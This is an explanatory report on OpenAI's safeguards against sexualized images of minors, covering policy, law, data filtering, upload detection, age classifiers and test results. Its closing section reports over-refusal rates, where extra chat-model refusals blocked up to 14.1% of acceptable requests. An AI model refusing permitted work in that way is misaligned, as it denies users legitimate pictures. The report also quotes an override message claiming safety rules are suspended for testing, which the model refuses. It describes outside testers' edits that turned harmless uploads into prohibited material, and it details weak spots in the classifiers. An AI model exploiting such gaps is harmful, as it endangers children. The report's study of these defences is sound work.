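# How OpenAI's image and video generators guard against sexualized depictions of minors

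## What OpenAI prohibits and which products the rules cover

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, has offered tools that generate images from text since 2022. From December 2024 until April 2026 it also ran Sora, a tool that generated video from text. The company prohibits using these tools to make sexual content involving anyone under 18. To enforce this rule, it removes child sexual abuse material from its training data, scans uploads, checks requests and finished images, and bans users who break the rule.

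The problem extends well beyond OpenAI. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and gets it removed, counted 3,440 AI-made videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The count includes all the videos its analysts found, whichever tool made them, so it does not measure OpenAI's products.

### What counts as CSAM

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is imagery that shows the sexual abuse or exploitation of anyone under 18, including AI-made imagery. US statutes still use the older term "child pornography".

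Recordings of real abuse are the clearest case of CSAM, and every new copy harms the child again. Realistic AI-made sexual images of children are also CSAM, and some have real victims because they are made from innocent photographs of them. OpenAI also bans sexualized drawings, cartoons and animations of children, even when they depict no real child. US law treats these less strictly than realistic images. Ordinary, non-sexual pictures of children, such as a birthday party or a schoolbook illustration, are lawful, though OpenAI places some extra limits on realistic ones.

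The engineering is hard because the filter has to allow ordinary pictures of children. Blocking every image of a child would easily satisfy the rule, but it would prevent parents, teachers and illustrators from making the pictures they need.

### The rule and whom it binds

OpenAI sets out its position in two documents. Its usage policies bind the people and companies who use its services, and its Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave.

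OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force in their present form since November 20, prohibit using its services to support the "sexual abuse, exploitation, or sexualisation of anyone under 18". The banned uses include child sexual abuse material (CSAM), "whether or not any portion is AI generated", as well as grooming and sextortion (blackmail with sexual images). A separate entry bans "sexualizing children", which matters for images because a picture can sexualize a child without meeting any legal definition of CSAM.

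Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), sexual content involving minors is the only category that a model must never produce. Other sensitive material, such as gore, is acceptable in some contexts. The ban covers fictional children as well as real ones, and it applies even when the user supplies the material and asks the model to alter it, as in image editing. OpenAI allows non-graphic discussion for education and in people's accounts of harm they have suffered, but it is hard to see how a sexual picture could qualify.

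OpenAI places this ban at its "root" level of authority, above instructions from the operator of a product, outside developers and users. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company created this level in September 2025 by renaming its "platform" level and raising it above system messages, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation begins. The platform level and system messages previously had equal authority. In one Model Spec example, the model is told in a system message that all safety rules are suspended for testing, and the correct response is still to refuse.

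OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. On October 29, 2026, it regrouped the guidance around five values and changed some default behaviors. The company's summary of the revision, in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, mentions no change to the ban on sexual content involving minors.

OpenAI's usage policies also apply to developers who build its image models into their own apps through its API, the interface that lets one program call another. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), the company notifies a developer when one of the developer's customers tries to generate or upload CSAM, and the developer can fix the problem by banning that customer. If the pattern persists and the developer does nothing, OpenAI bans the developer. Apps aimed at minors must also not allow any sexually explicit or suggestive content.

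Much of what OpenAI asks of developers is advice. Its developer guide, *Build with child safety in mind*, makes developers responsible for their users' compliance with the law and recommends measures such as a reporting button, human review and a stable identifier for each user. OpenAI's general moderation tool has a category for sexual content involving minors, but it works only on text, so a developer who relied on it would have no check for such content in images. OpenAI warns that the tool is no substitute for dedicated CSAM detection.

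### Depictions of minors and users who are minors

Preventing anyone from making sexual depictions of minors and keeping unsuitable material away from users who are minors are separate aims that people often confuse, and they need different safeguards. To block a sexualized image of a child, the system has to assess the image, whatever the user's age, but to stop a 15-year-old from generating a sexual image of adults, it needs the user's actual or estimated age.

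In its September 2025 account, OpenAI listed CSAM alongside dangerous challenges and the promotion of unhealthy dieting to minors. Its current usage policies have one list for sexual abuse and exploitation and another for teenagers' use of its products. The separation is not quite complete, because sexual roleplay involving minors appears in the list about teenagers.

The Model Spec has had a separate set of principles for users aged 13 to 17 since December 2025. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* commits the company to putting teenagers' safety first "even when it may conflict with other goals". Even when they work perfectly, safeguards of this kind, including special settings for teenagers' accounts, don't stop an adult who wants abusive images.

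### US law on AI-made material

Realistic AI-made CSAM is a federal crime in the United States, and Congress did not need an AI statute to make it one. The definition of child pornography in section 2256 of Title 18 includes three things:

- recordings of real minors in sexually explicit conduct;
- images that someone has created or altered so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in it;
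- computer-generated images that an ordinary viewer could not tell apart from a real minor engaging in it.

The "indistinguishable" test dates from 2003. A year earlier, in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, the Supreme Court had struck down a broader ban on images that merely appeared to show minors.

Drawings and cartoons fall outside that test. Section 1466A can make them criminal, whether or not the child exists, but generally only if they are obscene, a demanding standard. Some constitutional doubt remains even for obscene images. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-made images of minors at home, reasoning that the Constitution protects private possession of obscene material. The judge let charges of producing and distributing such images stand, and prosecutors appealed the dismissal.

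OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), also called its Child Safety Blueprint, cites the advocacy group Enough Abuse, which counted 45 states with laws on AI-made or computer-edited CSAM by August 2025. More than half of those laws dated from 2024 and 2025. Five states and the District of Columbia had no explicit provision.

### Why testing is legally difficult

Companies normally check a safeguard by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system break its rules. With an image generator and this particular rule, a successful test would create the illegal image. OpenAI points out that possessing or creating CSAM is a crime in the United States and concludes that red teaming with it is illegal, "even simulated". For realistic images that follows fairly directly from the federal definition, which has no general exemption for safety research. (For drawings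 the position is murkier, but a company would be unwise to build a testing program on the murk.)

OpenAI's usage policies also prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing safeguards, so outside researchers could lose access for running a test even where the law allows it.

Testing a detector is easier than testing a generator because nobody has to make new material. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US body that receives companies' reports of suspected CSAM, helped OpenAI train and evaluate a detection model that the company released in November 2026. Nobody can lawfully run the equivalent test on a generator, which would measure how often a determined attacker succeeds.

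OpenAI has asked legislators to change this. By September 2025 it was supporting New York's Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act, a bill to protect companies that responsibly report, detect and work to reduce AI-made CSAM. Its April 2026 Blueprint goes further. It recommends that states create a "safe harbor" from liability for good-faith detection, reporting, safety research and red teaming. It also asks federal policymakers for clear protections for "good-faith image-based red teaming", in cooperation with the Department of Justice.

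In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorize AI developers and child-safety organizations to test whether models can produce CSAM.

The Blueprint also covers failed attempts. If a filter blocks the image, a prosecutor may have no possession or production to charge, so OpenAI wants states to make clear that a deliberate attempt is itself a crime, including one made through a written prompt.

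A safe harbor would benefit OpenAI as well as children. The company's draft excludes negligent, reckless or unlawful conduct, so the scope of the protection would depend heavily on how a statute defined those words. The attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah, Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown, welcomed the Blueprint but added that any voluntary framework depends on specific commitments and on companies' willingness to be held accountable for them. Jackson and Brown co-chair an AI task force on which OpenAI is the industry co-chair, so their view is not fully independent.

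### The products

The rule has stayed broadly the same while the products under it have changed every few months.

| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| 2022 | DALL·E 2, an image generator |
| 2023 | DALL·E 3, its successor, also available inside ChatGPT |
| December 2024 | Sora, a video generator |
| March 2025 | GPT-4o image generation in ChatGPT |
| September 2025 | Sora 2, with a social app for sharing videos |
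| December 2025 | GPT-Image-1.5 |
| April 2026 | ChatGPT Images 2.0 |
| September 2026 | ChatGPT Images 2.5 |
| November 2026 | GPT-Image-2.6, for developers |

Several of these are no longer available. In April 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* gave May 12 as the retirement date for both DALL·E models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which describes that model's risks and safeguards, states that its protections rest on the same foundations as those of Images 2.0. OpenAI had earlier said that the protections for Images 2.0 rested on the same foundations as those for version 1.5.

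Sora's app and website closed on April 26, 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* gives commercial reasons for the closure: Sora used a great deal of scarce computing power, and OpenAI wanted to focus on fewer things. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set September 24, 2026 as the closing date for the Sora API, but OpenAI's developer *Changelog* has no entry confirming that the API closed that day. The *Changelog* also lists no new video model between June and early November. The closest product is GPT-Image-2.6, which can make short animated GIFs.

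### How to read a classifier's results

Most safeguards on these products depend on classifiers, which are models that assign images or text to categories. A classifier usually gives each item a score, and the system blocks the item or sends it for review if the score is above a threshold set by the company.

Suppose users upload 10,000 images and 100 of them break the rule. At one threshold, the classifier flags 150 images, 90 of which break the rule. Recall is the share of bad images that the classifier catches, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, here 90 out of 150, or 60%. If the company raises the threshold and the classifier flags 80 images, 76 of them correctly, precision rises to 95% and recall falls to 76%. The classifier then blocks fewer innocent users but misses 14 more bad images.

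Precision also depends on how rare the bad images are. If only 10 of the 10,000 images break the rule, the classifier at the lower threshold catches 9 and flags about 60 harmless ones. Its precision is then roughly 13%, although the classifier is no worse than before. Precision measured on a test set full of violations can therefore be a poor guide to precision in everyday use.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated its new CSAM detector would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. The new tool would flag 52 images for every 100 the old one flagged, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, would be nearly twice as high. Recall, the share of abusive images found, would be about the same, but the comparison doesn't give a figure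 for either tool's recall because it leaves out the abusive images that both missed.

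## Filtering training data and detecting abuse material in uploads

OpenAI first has to choose between recall and precision when it selects the training images for a model. It trained DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. Leaving an image out of the training data is much easier than removing its influence from a trained model.

### How OpenAI filtered DALL·E 2's data

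OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, published in 2022, describes training-data filtering in far more detail than any of the company's later system cards. It covers classifiers for graphic violence and for sexual content in general but mentions no separate filter for CSAM.

The team first wrote a specification of what counted as a sexual or violent image. For each category, it collected a few hundred examples that fit the specification and a few hundred that didn't, enough to train a rough classifier. It then improved the classifier through active learning, in which people use the current model's output to help choose which images to label next.

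To reduce false alarms, the team set the classifier's threshold low enough to flag nearly every bad image, along with many harmless ones, and had people label the flagged images. Most were harmless, so the labels helped correct the classifier's mistakes, and the labelers saw fewer disturbing pictures.

Because labeling flagged images doesn't uncover the ones a classifier misses, the team also trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different portions of the labeled data. It noted which sexual or violent images these versions tended to misclassify as harmless, then searched the unlabeled collection for similar images, which people also labeled.

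For the final pass over the whole dataset, OpenAI chose a threshold that favored recall. The filters removed about 5% of the images, or ten million or more, most of which broke no rule. OpenAI accepted losing acceptable images because it could always teach a model more later. To check the filters' effect, it trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with identical settings, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. The model trained on filtered data generally produced less explicit material when asked for it, though OpenAI gave no rate.

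As a side effect, the filtering made captions containing the word "woman" 14% less frequent, compared with 6% for "man". When OpenAI prompted the filtered model for a chief executive, almost all the images showed men. OpenAI suspected that the web shows women in sexualized settings more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased. It also counted the word "kid", which would be more informative here, but did not publish the figure.

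OpenAI corrected the skew by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. To do this without listing every affected category by hand, OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate how likely an image was to have come from the original dataset rather than the filtered one. If that likelihood was 80%, the image's weight was 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4. OpenAI kept this classifier weak so that it would detect the broad kinds of image that had become scarce instead of relearning the filter's rule. The new weights reduced the changes for "woman" and "man" to about 1% each.

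The same project dealt with memorization. Models that preceded DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced training pictures exactly, which OpenAI traced to pictures with many near-copies in the data. After removing the near-copies, almost a quarter of the dataset, it found no reproduced pictures in a test of 50,000 prompts. OpenAI's stated concerns were originality, copyright and privacy, but the result also matters for abuse imagery, because a model that memorizes training pictures could reproduce one the filters missed.

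### What the later system cards disclose

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and relied more on narrow filters for the most graphic kinds. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, the change enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women. The looser filters presumably also let in more pictures of adults that were mildly sexual.

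The December 2024 card for the first Sora model describes a filter that removed the most explicit, violent or otherwise sensitive material from all its datasets, using an extension of the DALL·E methods. The September 2025 Sora 2 card lists sexual content involving a minor among the things OpenAI's classifiers were meant to keep out. The September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 says in nearly the same words that OpenAI uses safety classifiers "to help prevent or reduce the use of" such content.

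The cards disclose little else on the subject. OpenAI doesn't say how many images it removed, what share of bad images its filters missed or how much adult sexual content remained. The 5% figure for DALL·E 2 is four years old and describes a model that OpenAI has retired.

### Why removing CSAM is not enough

Anyone who trains on web data has to check it for CSAM, because it does turn up there. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,000 suspected links to CSAM in LAION-5B, a public dataset of over 5.8 billion links to captioned images. Outside child-protection organizations confirmed about 1,000 of them. OpenAI has not said that it trained on LAION-5B, so the finding does not show whether OpenAI's data contained CSAM.

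OpenAI detects and removes CSAM from its training data and reports confirmed cases to the authorities. Even perfect removal would leave a problem, because image models can combine things they have learned separately. For example, a model can draw an astronaut on a horse without having seen a picture of one. Similarly, a model that has learned what children look like from family photographs and what sexual imagery looks like from pictures of adults may be able to combine the two.

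Thorn, an American nonprofit that builds child-protection technology, and All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit concerned with responsible technology, published the Safety by Design principles in April 2024 with commitments from OpenAI and other AI companies. The signatories agreed to remove child sexual abuse material from their training data and to address the risk of having depictions of children alongside adult sexual content in the same image, video or audio training data. A developer can reduce that risk by removing the sexual content, the depictions of children, or both. OpenAI also agreed to publish progress updates every year.

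OpenAI filters sexual images out of its training data but keeps ordinary images of children. Removing those too would leave the model unable to draw scenes such as a child's birthday party, and it is hard to do thoroughly. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* compares more than 20 automatic methods for finding children in captioned images. The best method detected 94% of them, a rate that would leave 3 million images of children in a dataset that started with 50 million.

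The researchers then trained models on filtered versions of two public datasets and tested whether the models could still produce a child wearing glasses, a harmless stand-in for the combination of children and sexual content, which nobody may lawfully test. The models could, and needed only modestly more attempts. The researchers concluded that filtering out children gives limited protection when a company keeps its model on its own servers, as OpenAI does with its image generators, and none when outsiders can download the model and retrain it. Glasses are an imperfect proxy, but the result suggests that data filtering should be treated as only one of several safeguards.

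### What happens to an upload

Users can also bring abuse material to OpenAI themselves, by uploading a picture for ChatGPT to describe or edit. As OpenAI described the process in September 2025, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Software computes a digital fingerprint, or hash, of the file and compares it with the fingerprints of known CSAM. OpenAI uses a library vetted by Thorn as well as material that its own child safety team has flagged.
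2. A classifier made by Thorn looks for CSAM that is not in any library. A hit at either stage lets OpenAI stop the model from complying with the user's request.
3. Trained staff review material when a classifier has flagged possible abuse.
4. OpenAI reports CSAM to NCMEC. If there are signs that abuse is continuing, investigators compile a supplementary report so that NCMEC can give the case priority.
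5. OpenAI bans the account, and its investigators watch for banned users who return under new ones.

The first step uses "perceptual" hashes, which depend on how a picture looks and not on the exact data in the file. OpenAI explains in its guidance for developers that these hashes can still match a copy that someone has resized or compressed. A match is strong evidence because somebody has already examined the original. But a newly made image isn't in any library, and AI can produce new images endlessly, so the classifier has become more important.

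Thorn markets its tools for checking training data, uploads and a model's output. In its 2025 account, OpenAI mentions Thorn's classifier only for uploads and doesn't name the tools that check training data.

OpenAI publishes counts of its reports to NCMEC. It made 75,027 reports about 74,559 pieces of content in the first half of 2025, compared with 947 reports about 3,252 pieces a year earlier. The company attributed the increase to greater capacity to review cases, more products that accept image uploads, and more users.

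The figure of 75,027 covers both uploads and requests that OpenAI reported, so it includes existing photographs and prompts that never produced a picture. It doesn't measure how many abusive images OpenAI's models made or how much abuse exists. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), from ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety software, makes the general point that such figures reflect detection and reporting, and could rise with better tools even if the amount of abuse stayed the same.

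### The classifier of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released its own classifier for detecting CSAM that is not in any library of known material. The classifier scores how likely each image is to be CSAM, and a separate signal indicates whether suspected material may be AI-made. OpenAI described it as the first broadly available tool with such a signal, according to Newsroom America. Reviewers can use the signal to decide what to look at first, because a child in a photograph may need rescuing. An AI-made image may show no real person, though it may also be an altered picture of a real child.

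Training a detector requires examples that almost nobody may lawfully hold. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that NCMEC's help let OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases.

The classifier is free for organizations that OpenAI approves. They must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. OpenAI tells developers never to submit material they already know is CSAM. Reviewers are still necessary because, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026), a score alone can't establish that an image shows abuse.

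#### Results on real uploads

OpenAI estimated from images uploaded to ChatGPT that there would be 48% fewer flags for about the same number of abusive images caught. A flagged image would then be about 1.9 times (1/0.52) as likely to contain abuse, which agrees with OpenAI's statement that the likelihood roughly doubled.

The same figures limit how precise the old tool could have been. If the new tool finds about as many abusive images with only 52 flags, at most about 52 of the old tool's 100 flags were correct, and at least about 48 were false alarms. The figures don't set a minimum precision for the new tool. A rise from 5% to just under 10% would fit the 48% figure as well as a rise from 50% to 96%, but most of the flags reviewers checked would still be false alarms in the first case, and very few would be in the second.

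Three companies that tried the classifier early reported results of their own, which Newsroom America lists:

| Company | Result |
|---|---|
| fal, which hosts image and video models | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM |
| invideo AI, a video-making service | One in four flagged cases led to a ban |
| SafetyKit, a content-moderation company | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children |

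These figures can't be ranked because they measure different things. The fal figure is precision on only the classifier's highest-confidence flags. The invideo figure is a ban rate, which depends on the company's rules as well as the classifier. SafetyKit's 90% is recall for one kind of material, and it means little without the number of harmless drawings the classifier also flagged. The result is still encouraging because OpenAI bans sexualized drawings of minors, which the law treats unevenly.

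#### Results by race and age

OpenAI (2026) published a model card with the classifier, describing how it built and tested the model and where the model performs poorly. The worst result was for CSAM images tagged as showing Black people. At the reported setting, the main signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of these images, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the test.

The classifier missed about 39% of the images tagged as Black and between 10% and 16% of the others, so it was roughly two and a half to four times as likely to miss a Black-tagged image. Rodriguez and colleagues warn that, if the test set reflects real-world images, abuse of Black children could go undetected more often. A lower threshold would catch more of the Black-tagged images but also give reviewers more false alarms.

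The cause isn't established. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that OpenAI depends on data from third parties, and that a classifier trained on another collection, such as the British government's Child Abuse Imagery Database, would probably perform differently. They also criticize the categories because US racial labels don't measure physical appearance, which an image classifier has to rely on.

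Their overall verdict is favorable. Makers of such classifiers had previously published no model cards, so nobody can tell whether competing tools work better or worse for Black children. The researchers credit OpenAI with making the disparity visible and say that it should now investigate the causes and show improvement. One of them, Camille François, works with ROOST, which built the classifier into its own review software for the launch, so the praise doesn't come entirely from outsiders, though this connection also makes the criticism more credible.

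According to ROOST, the model card also reports weaker performance on images of the youngest children. OpenAI had not tested the classifier on video, a large gap because AI-made abuse videos are multiplying. The card states that precision on a prepared test set can differ greatly from precision on live traffic. OpenAI has called for shared, independent benchmarks of CSAM detectors, and ROOST has started a research project, led by Rebecca Portnoff, on the detectors' accuracy.

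### Warnings, suspensions and bans

On the same day, OpenAI changed its treatment of users. Under its 2025 policy, the child safety team reported all instances of CSAM to NCMEC, "including uploads and requests", and immediately banned the accounts. Under the November 2026 measures, a ChatGPT user who tries to find abusive material sees a warning that explains the consequences and points to specialist help. OpenAI removes the conversation and suspends access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions, closure of the account or a report to the authorities.

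The most plausible reading is that the warnings are for people who look for material and the immediate bans are for people who upload it or clearly try to generate it, in which case the rules are compatible. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) describes the warnings as a response to prompts "seeking material that sexualizes children", and OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* presents the new measures as additions to its existing work to detect, block and report abuse. US law is consistent with this reading for uploads, because a company that learns of apparent CSAM on its service has to report it and can't wait for a second offense.

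Both policies cover written requests for CSAM. Read literally, the 2025 policy required OpenAI to report and ban a user after a first request, but a first request can now lead to a one-day suspension. For at least some requests, OpenAI has therefore either softened its rule or written down a distinction that its staff were already making.

The argument for the milder response is that a warning with an offer of help might stop someone from looking for abuse material elsewhere, whereas a ban only removes them from one service. The drawback is that a person who sought such material can be back on ChatGPT the next day. OpenAI developed its approach with two organizations that work to prevent child sexual abuse, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation in Britain and Protect Children in Finland. It also consulted academics, including Joel Scanlan of the University of Tasmania, whose work includes an independent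 evaluation of a trial of such warnings.

Bans also have limits, since some banned users open new accounts or move to another company's product. OpenAI has joined Lantern, a program through which companies share signals about child sexual exploitation across their platforms. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, runs the program.

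## Detecting minors and blocking sexual images

To keep a sexual image of a minor from appearing, and not just warn or ban the user, ChatGPT has to recognize the problem while it handles the request. This often means judging whether the person in a picture is under 18.

### The path of a request through Images 2.5

Suppose someone uploads a family photograph and asks ChatGPT Images 2.5 to turn it into a watercolor. Besides scanning the upload for CSAM, OpenAI handles the request as follows:

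1. A language model compares the request with OpenAI's policies before anything reaches the image generator, and refuses it if it breaks them.
2. A safety reasoning monitor examines the text and the photograph going into the generator. The monitor is a model that OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies and about what the user intends. If it finds a violation, generation stops.
3. The generator makes the watercolor.
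4. The monitor examines the finished picture and withholds it if it breaks a policy.

The system also analyzes the photograph and the written request together, because an acceptable photograph and an acceptable-sounding request can together produce a harmful edit. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) reports that outside testers of the first Sora showed that its classifiers needed strengthening against edits that turned harmless uploads into prohibited material.

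OpenAI adds that it runs "multiple evaluation stacks" for higher-risk categories around minors. It doesn't explain the phrase, which could mean extra checks on each request or extra analysis afterwards.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test of both checks on 3,112 prompts designed to produce images that broke OpenAI's rules, covering violence and other categories as well as sexual content. An automated grader judged 685 of the resulting images to be violations. The check on images caught 87.3% of them and the check on prompts caught 77.2%. Together they caught 96.1% and missed 27 images. If the two checks failed independently, both would miss about 2.9% of the violations (12.7% of 22.8%). They actually missed 3.9%, so their failures overlap only slightly more than chance would predict, and it is worth having both.

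Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, which OpenAI trained to turn a bad request into a harmless picture. Only 6.7% of attempts in this mode produced a violation, compared with 22% in the ordinary mode. But the checks caught just 87.5% of those violations, perhaps because the ones that remained were harder to recognize. Almost the same share of attempts ended safely in both modes, 99.2% in thinking mode and 99.1% in the ordinary mode.

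### What changed after DALL·E 3

DALL·E 3 was a separate model that ChatGPT called when a user wanted a picture. OpenAI's defenses against explicit images at that time included prompt rewriting, lists of blocked words, and classifiers run on the finished image.

In March 2025 OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, its chat model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) identifies new risks from the model's ability to transform uploaded images and produce pictures that look like photographs. The chat model could now refuse a request before calling the image tool. If it called the tool, classifiers checked the prompt and any uploaded images. Classifiers for CSAM, including one made by Thorn, and a safety reasoning monitor then checked the generated image.

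OpenAI described that monitor as a check on finished images, but by Images 2.0 it was also checking inputs. In Images 2.5, a language model does the first policy check, which OpenAI had earlier attributed to "safety classifiers". A language model can use context more than a list of forbidden words can, but OpenAI hasn't published a test that isolates the effect of this change.

### Limits on realistic images of minors

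The first Sora was open only to adults, and its rules prohibited depicting real minors. If a user uploaded a picture to animate, a classifier checked it for anyone under 18, and Sora rejected the request if the classifier found one. Users could still describe a minor in text, but Sora then applied much stricter thresholds for sexual, violent and self-harm content to both the request and the finished video. It allowed drawn and animated children as long as the content was not sexual.

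OpenAI checked finished videos with a general moderation classifier and a child-safety classifier from DALL·E. The classifiers scanned two frames per second, or about 40 frames of the longest video Sora could make, and Sora blocked the whole video if they flagged it as unsafe. OpenAI also planned to have people review possible child-safety violations.

GPT-4o's image generator was open to teenagers as well as adults. At launch it could make realistic, non-sexual pictures of children from text, but OpenAI barred edits to uploaded photographs of children. The distinction makes sense because an edited photograph shows a real child, whereas a picture made from a general description usually doesn't. But GPT-4o could often draw a public figure from a name alone, so OpenAI sought to block realistic images of underage public figures, while allowing images of adult public figures unless they opted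 out. With DALL·E it had tried to block public figures of any age.

OpenAI deliberately applied stricter rules where minors were involved. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), Joanne Jang, who led model behavior at OpenAI, explained why the company was loosening many of its image rules. She wrote that broad restrictions stop people from making useful things, and that this loss is hard to see. But where a decision involved younger users, the company chose "stronger protections and tighter guardrails".

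#### Can ChatGPT now edit photographs of children?

It is unclear whether OpenAI still bans such edits. In March 2025 it said it would consider whether it could safely allow them in the future. Neither the system card for Images 2.5 nor OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), mentions the ban or its removal, although the post promotes the model's skill at working from photographs of familiar people.

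OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, last updated in July 2025, forbids editing pictures of real people without their explicit consent. It has no separate rule on photographs of children and doesn't specify whether a parent can consent for a child.

Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) has the closest thing to evidence from actual use. Its reporter mentions having used AI image tools to make soccer cards for a son's team, but the remark doesn't make clear which tool the reporter used or whether the cards were based on photographs of the children.

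### The first Sora's under-18 classifier

The system has to estimate age from a picture to enforce these limits. OpenAI tested the first Sora's classifier on 4,974 images, about 40% of them drawn, animated or otherwise fictitious in style. The classifier was supposed to flag only realistic children.

| Type of image | Number tested | Flagged as a child | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic child | 1,589 | 1,555 | 97.86% |
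| Realistic adult | 1,370 | 36 | 97.37% |
| Fictitious adult | 965 | 7 | 99.27% |
| Fictitious child | 1,050 | 323 | 69.24% |

(The percentages for adults here follow from the counts. OpenAI printed 99.28% for realistic adults and 97.37% for fictitious ones, so it appears to have swapped them.)

The classifier caught 1,555 of the 1,589 realistic children and missed 34, a recall of 97.86%. It flagged 1,921 images in total, so its precision was 80.95%. Of the 366 false alarms, 323 were fictitious children. The classifier was therefore much better at telling children from adults than at telling realistic children from cartoon ones. If the test images were typical, an illustrator animating a drawing of a child had almost a one in three chance of a false alarm.

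With the fictitious images left out, precision rises to 97.7%. That figure still depends on a test set in which more than half the realistic images showed children. If users uploaded 10,000 realistic pictures and 100 of them showed children, the classifier would, at the same error rates, flag about 98 of those 100 and wrongly flag about 260 of the 9,900 pictures of adults. Only about 27% of its flags would be correct. If 1,000 of the pictures showed children, precision would be roughly 80%.

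Low precision matters less for the under-18 classifier than for a CSAM detector. When the classifier mistook an adult for a minor, the adult didn't get a video, whereas a CSAM detector's mistake can send an innocent picture to a reviewer who is looking for a crime. But across millions of uploads, even small error rates would frustrate many people.

### GPT-4o's classifier and doubtful ages

For GPT-4o, OpenAI built a new classifier on the basis of Sora's. It sorted uploads into three groups: no realistic person, a realistic adult or a realistic child. A picture containing both an adult and a child counted as a child. OpenAI tested it on nearly 4,000 images, with these results:

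| Category | Number of images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any realistic person | 2,033 | 0.905 | 0.99 |
| Realistic adult | 919 | 0.80 | 0.776 |
| Realistic child | 1,113 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

Recall for children was about the same as Sora's, but recall for adults was much worse. The classifier failed to classify about 206 of the 919 realistic adults correctly. It can't have classified many of them as drawings, because it classified 99% of all realistic people as realistic. It must have classified most of them as children, or roughly one adult in five. The first Sora's classifier made that mistake with 2.6% of realistic adults.

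The two tests used different images, and OpenAI doesn't describe how it chose the adults for either. The classifier would make more mistakes on a test set with many young-looking adults than on ordinary uploads. If the one-in-five rate held among 10,000 uploads, 100 of which showed children, the classifier would catch 97 children and wrongly flag about 2,000 adults, a precision of about 5%.

OpenAI accepted some of these mistakes deliberately. It tuned the classifier to label doubtful cases as children and acknowledged that it might flag younger-looking adults. That is reasonable because a missed child could lead to abuse imagery, while a mislabeled adult loses the ability to edit a photograph. But a 25-year-old who looks 17 is likely to be mislabeled each time.

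Age-classification errors may also vary by race. OpenAI acknowledged in the Sora card that age-prediction models can be racially biased and may systematically underestimate the ages of people from certain groups. Adults in those groups would then face more refusals. Overestimating some children's ages would be more dangerous because it would leave them with weaker protection. OpenAI published no racial breakdown for either classifier.

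### Tests on sexual content

OpenAI has published test results on sexual content for several of its generators. In the table below, "unsafe" is the share of tests in which prohibited material got through, and "over-refused" is the share of acceptable requests or outputs that the safeguards blocked.

| System and test | Unsafe | Over-refused |
|---|---|---|
| First Sora, nudity and suggestive content | 2.41% | Not given |
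| GPT-4o, human-written tests, filters only | 2.9% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o, human-written tests, filters and chat refusals | 2.1% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o, automated tests, filters only | 1.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o, automated tests, filters and chat refusals | 0.8% | 14.1% |
| Sora 2, adult sexual content, no real person's likeness | 3.96% | 3.80% |
| Sora 2, adult sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 1.60% | 2.40% |
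| Images 2.0 | 2.07% | Not given |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 1.04% | Not given |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 0.52% | Not given |

The rows don't rank the systems, because OpenAI changed the prompts and the method from one system to the next. For the first Sora, it counted how many of about 200 violating samples got past the filters. For Images 2.5, it counted every prompt designed to cause a violation, including those that led to a harmless picture.

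#### GPT-4o and the cost of caution

When the GPT-4o chat model, as well as the filters, could refuse requests, unsafe sexual images fell by 0.8 percentage points on 364 human-written examples, and refusals of acceptable requests rose by 2.8 points. On 927 automated examples, unsafe images fell by 0.2 points and such refusals rose by 1.6.

Whether that trade-off is justified depends on what the blocked images would have shown. Almost anyone would accept refusing several harmless requests to stop one sexual image of a child, but it is hard to justify refusing them to stop one mildly suggestive picture of an adult. OpenAI's results for erotic content don't separate these two kinds of image.

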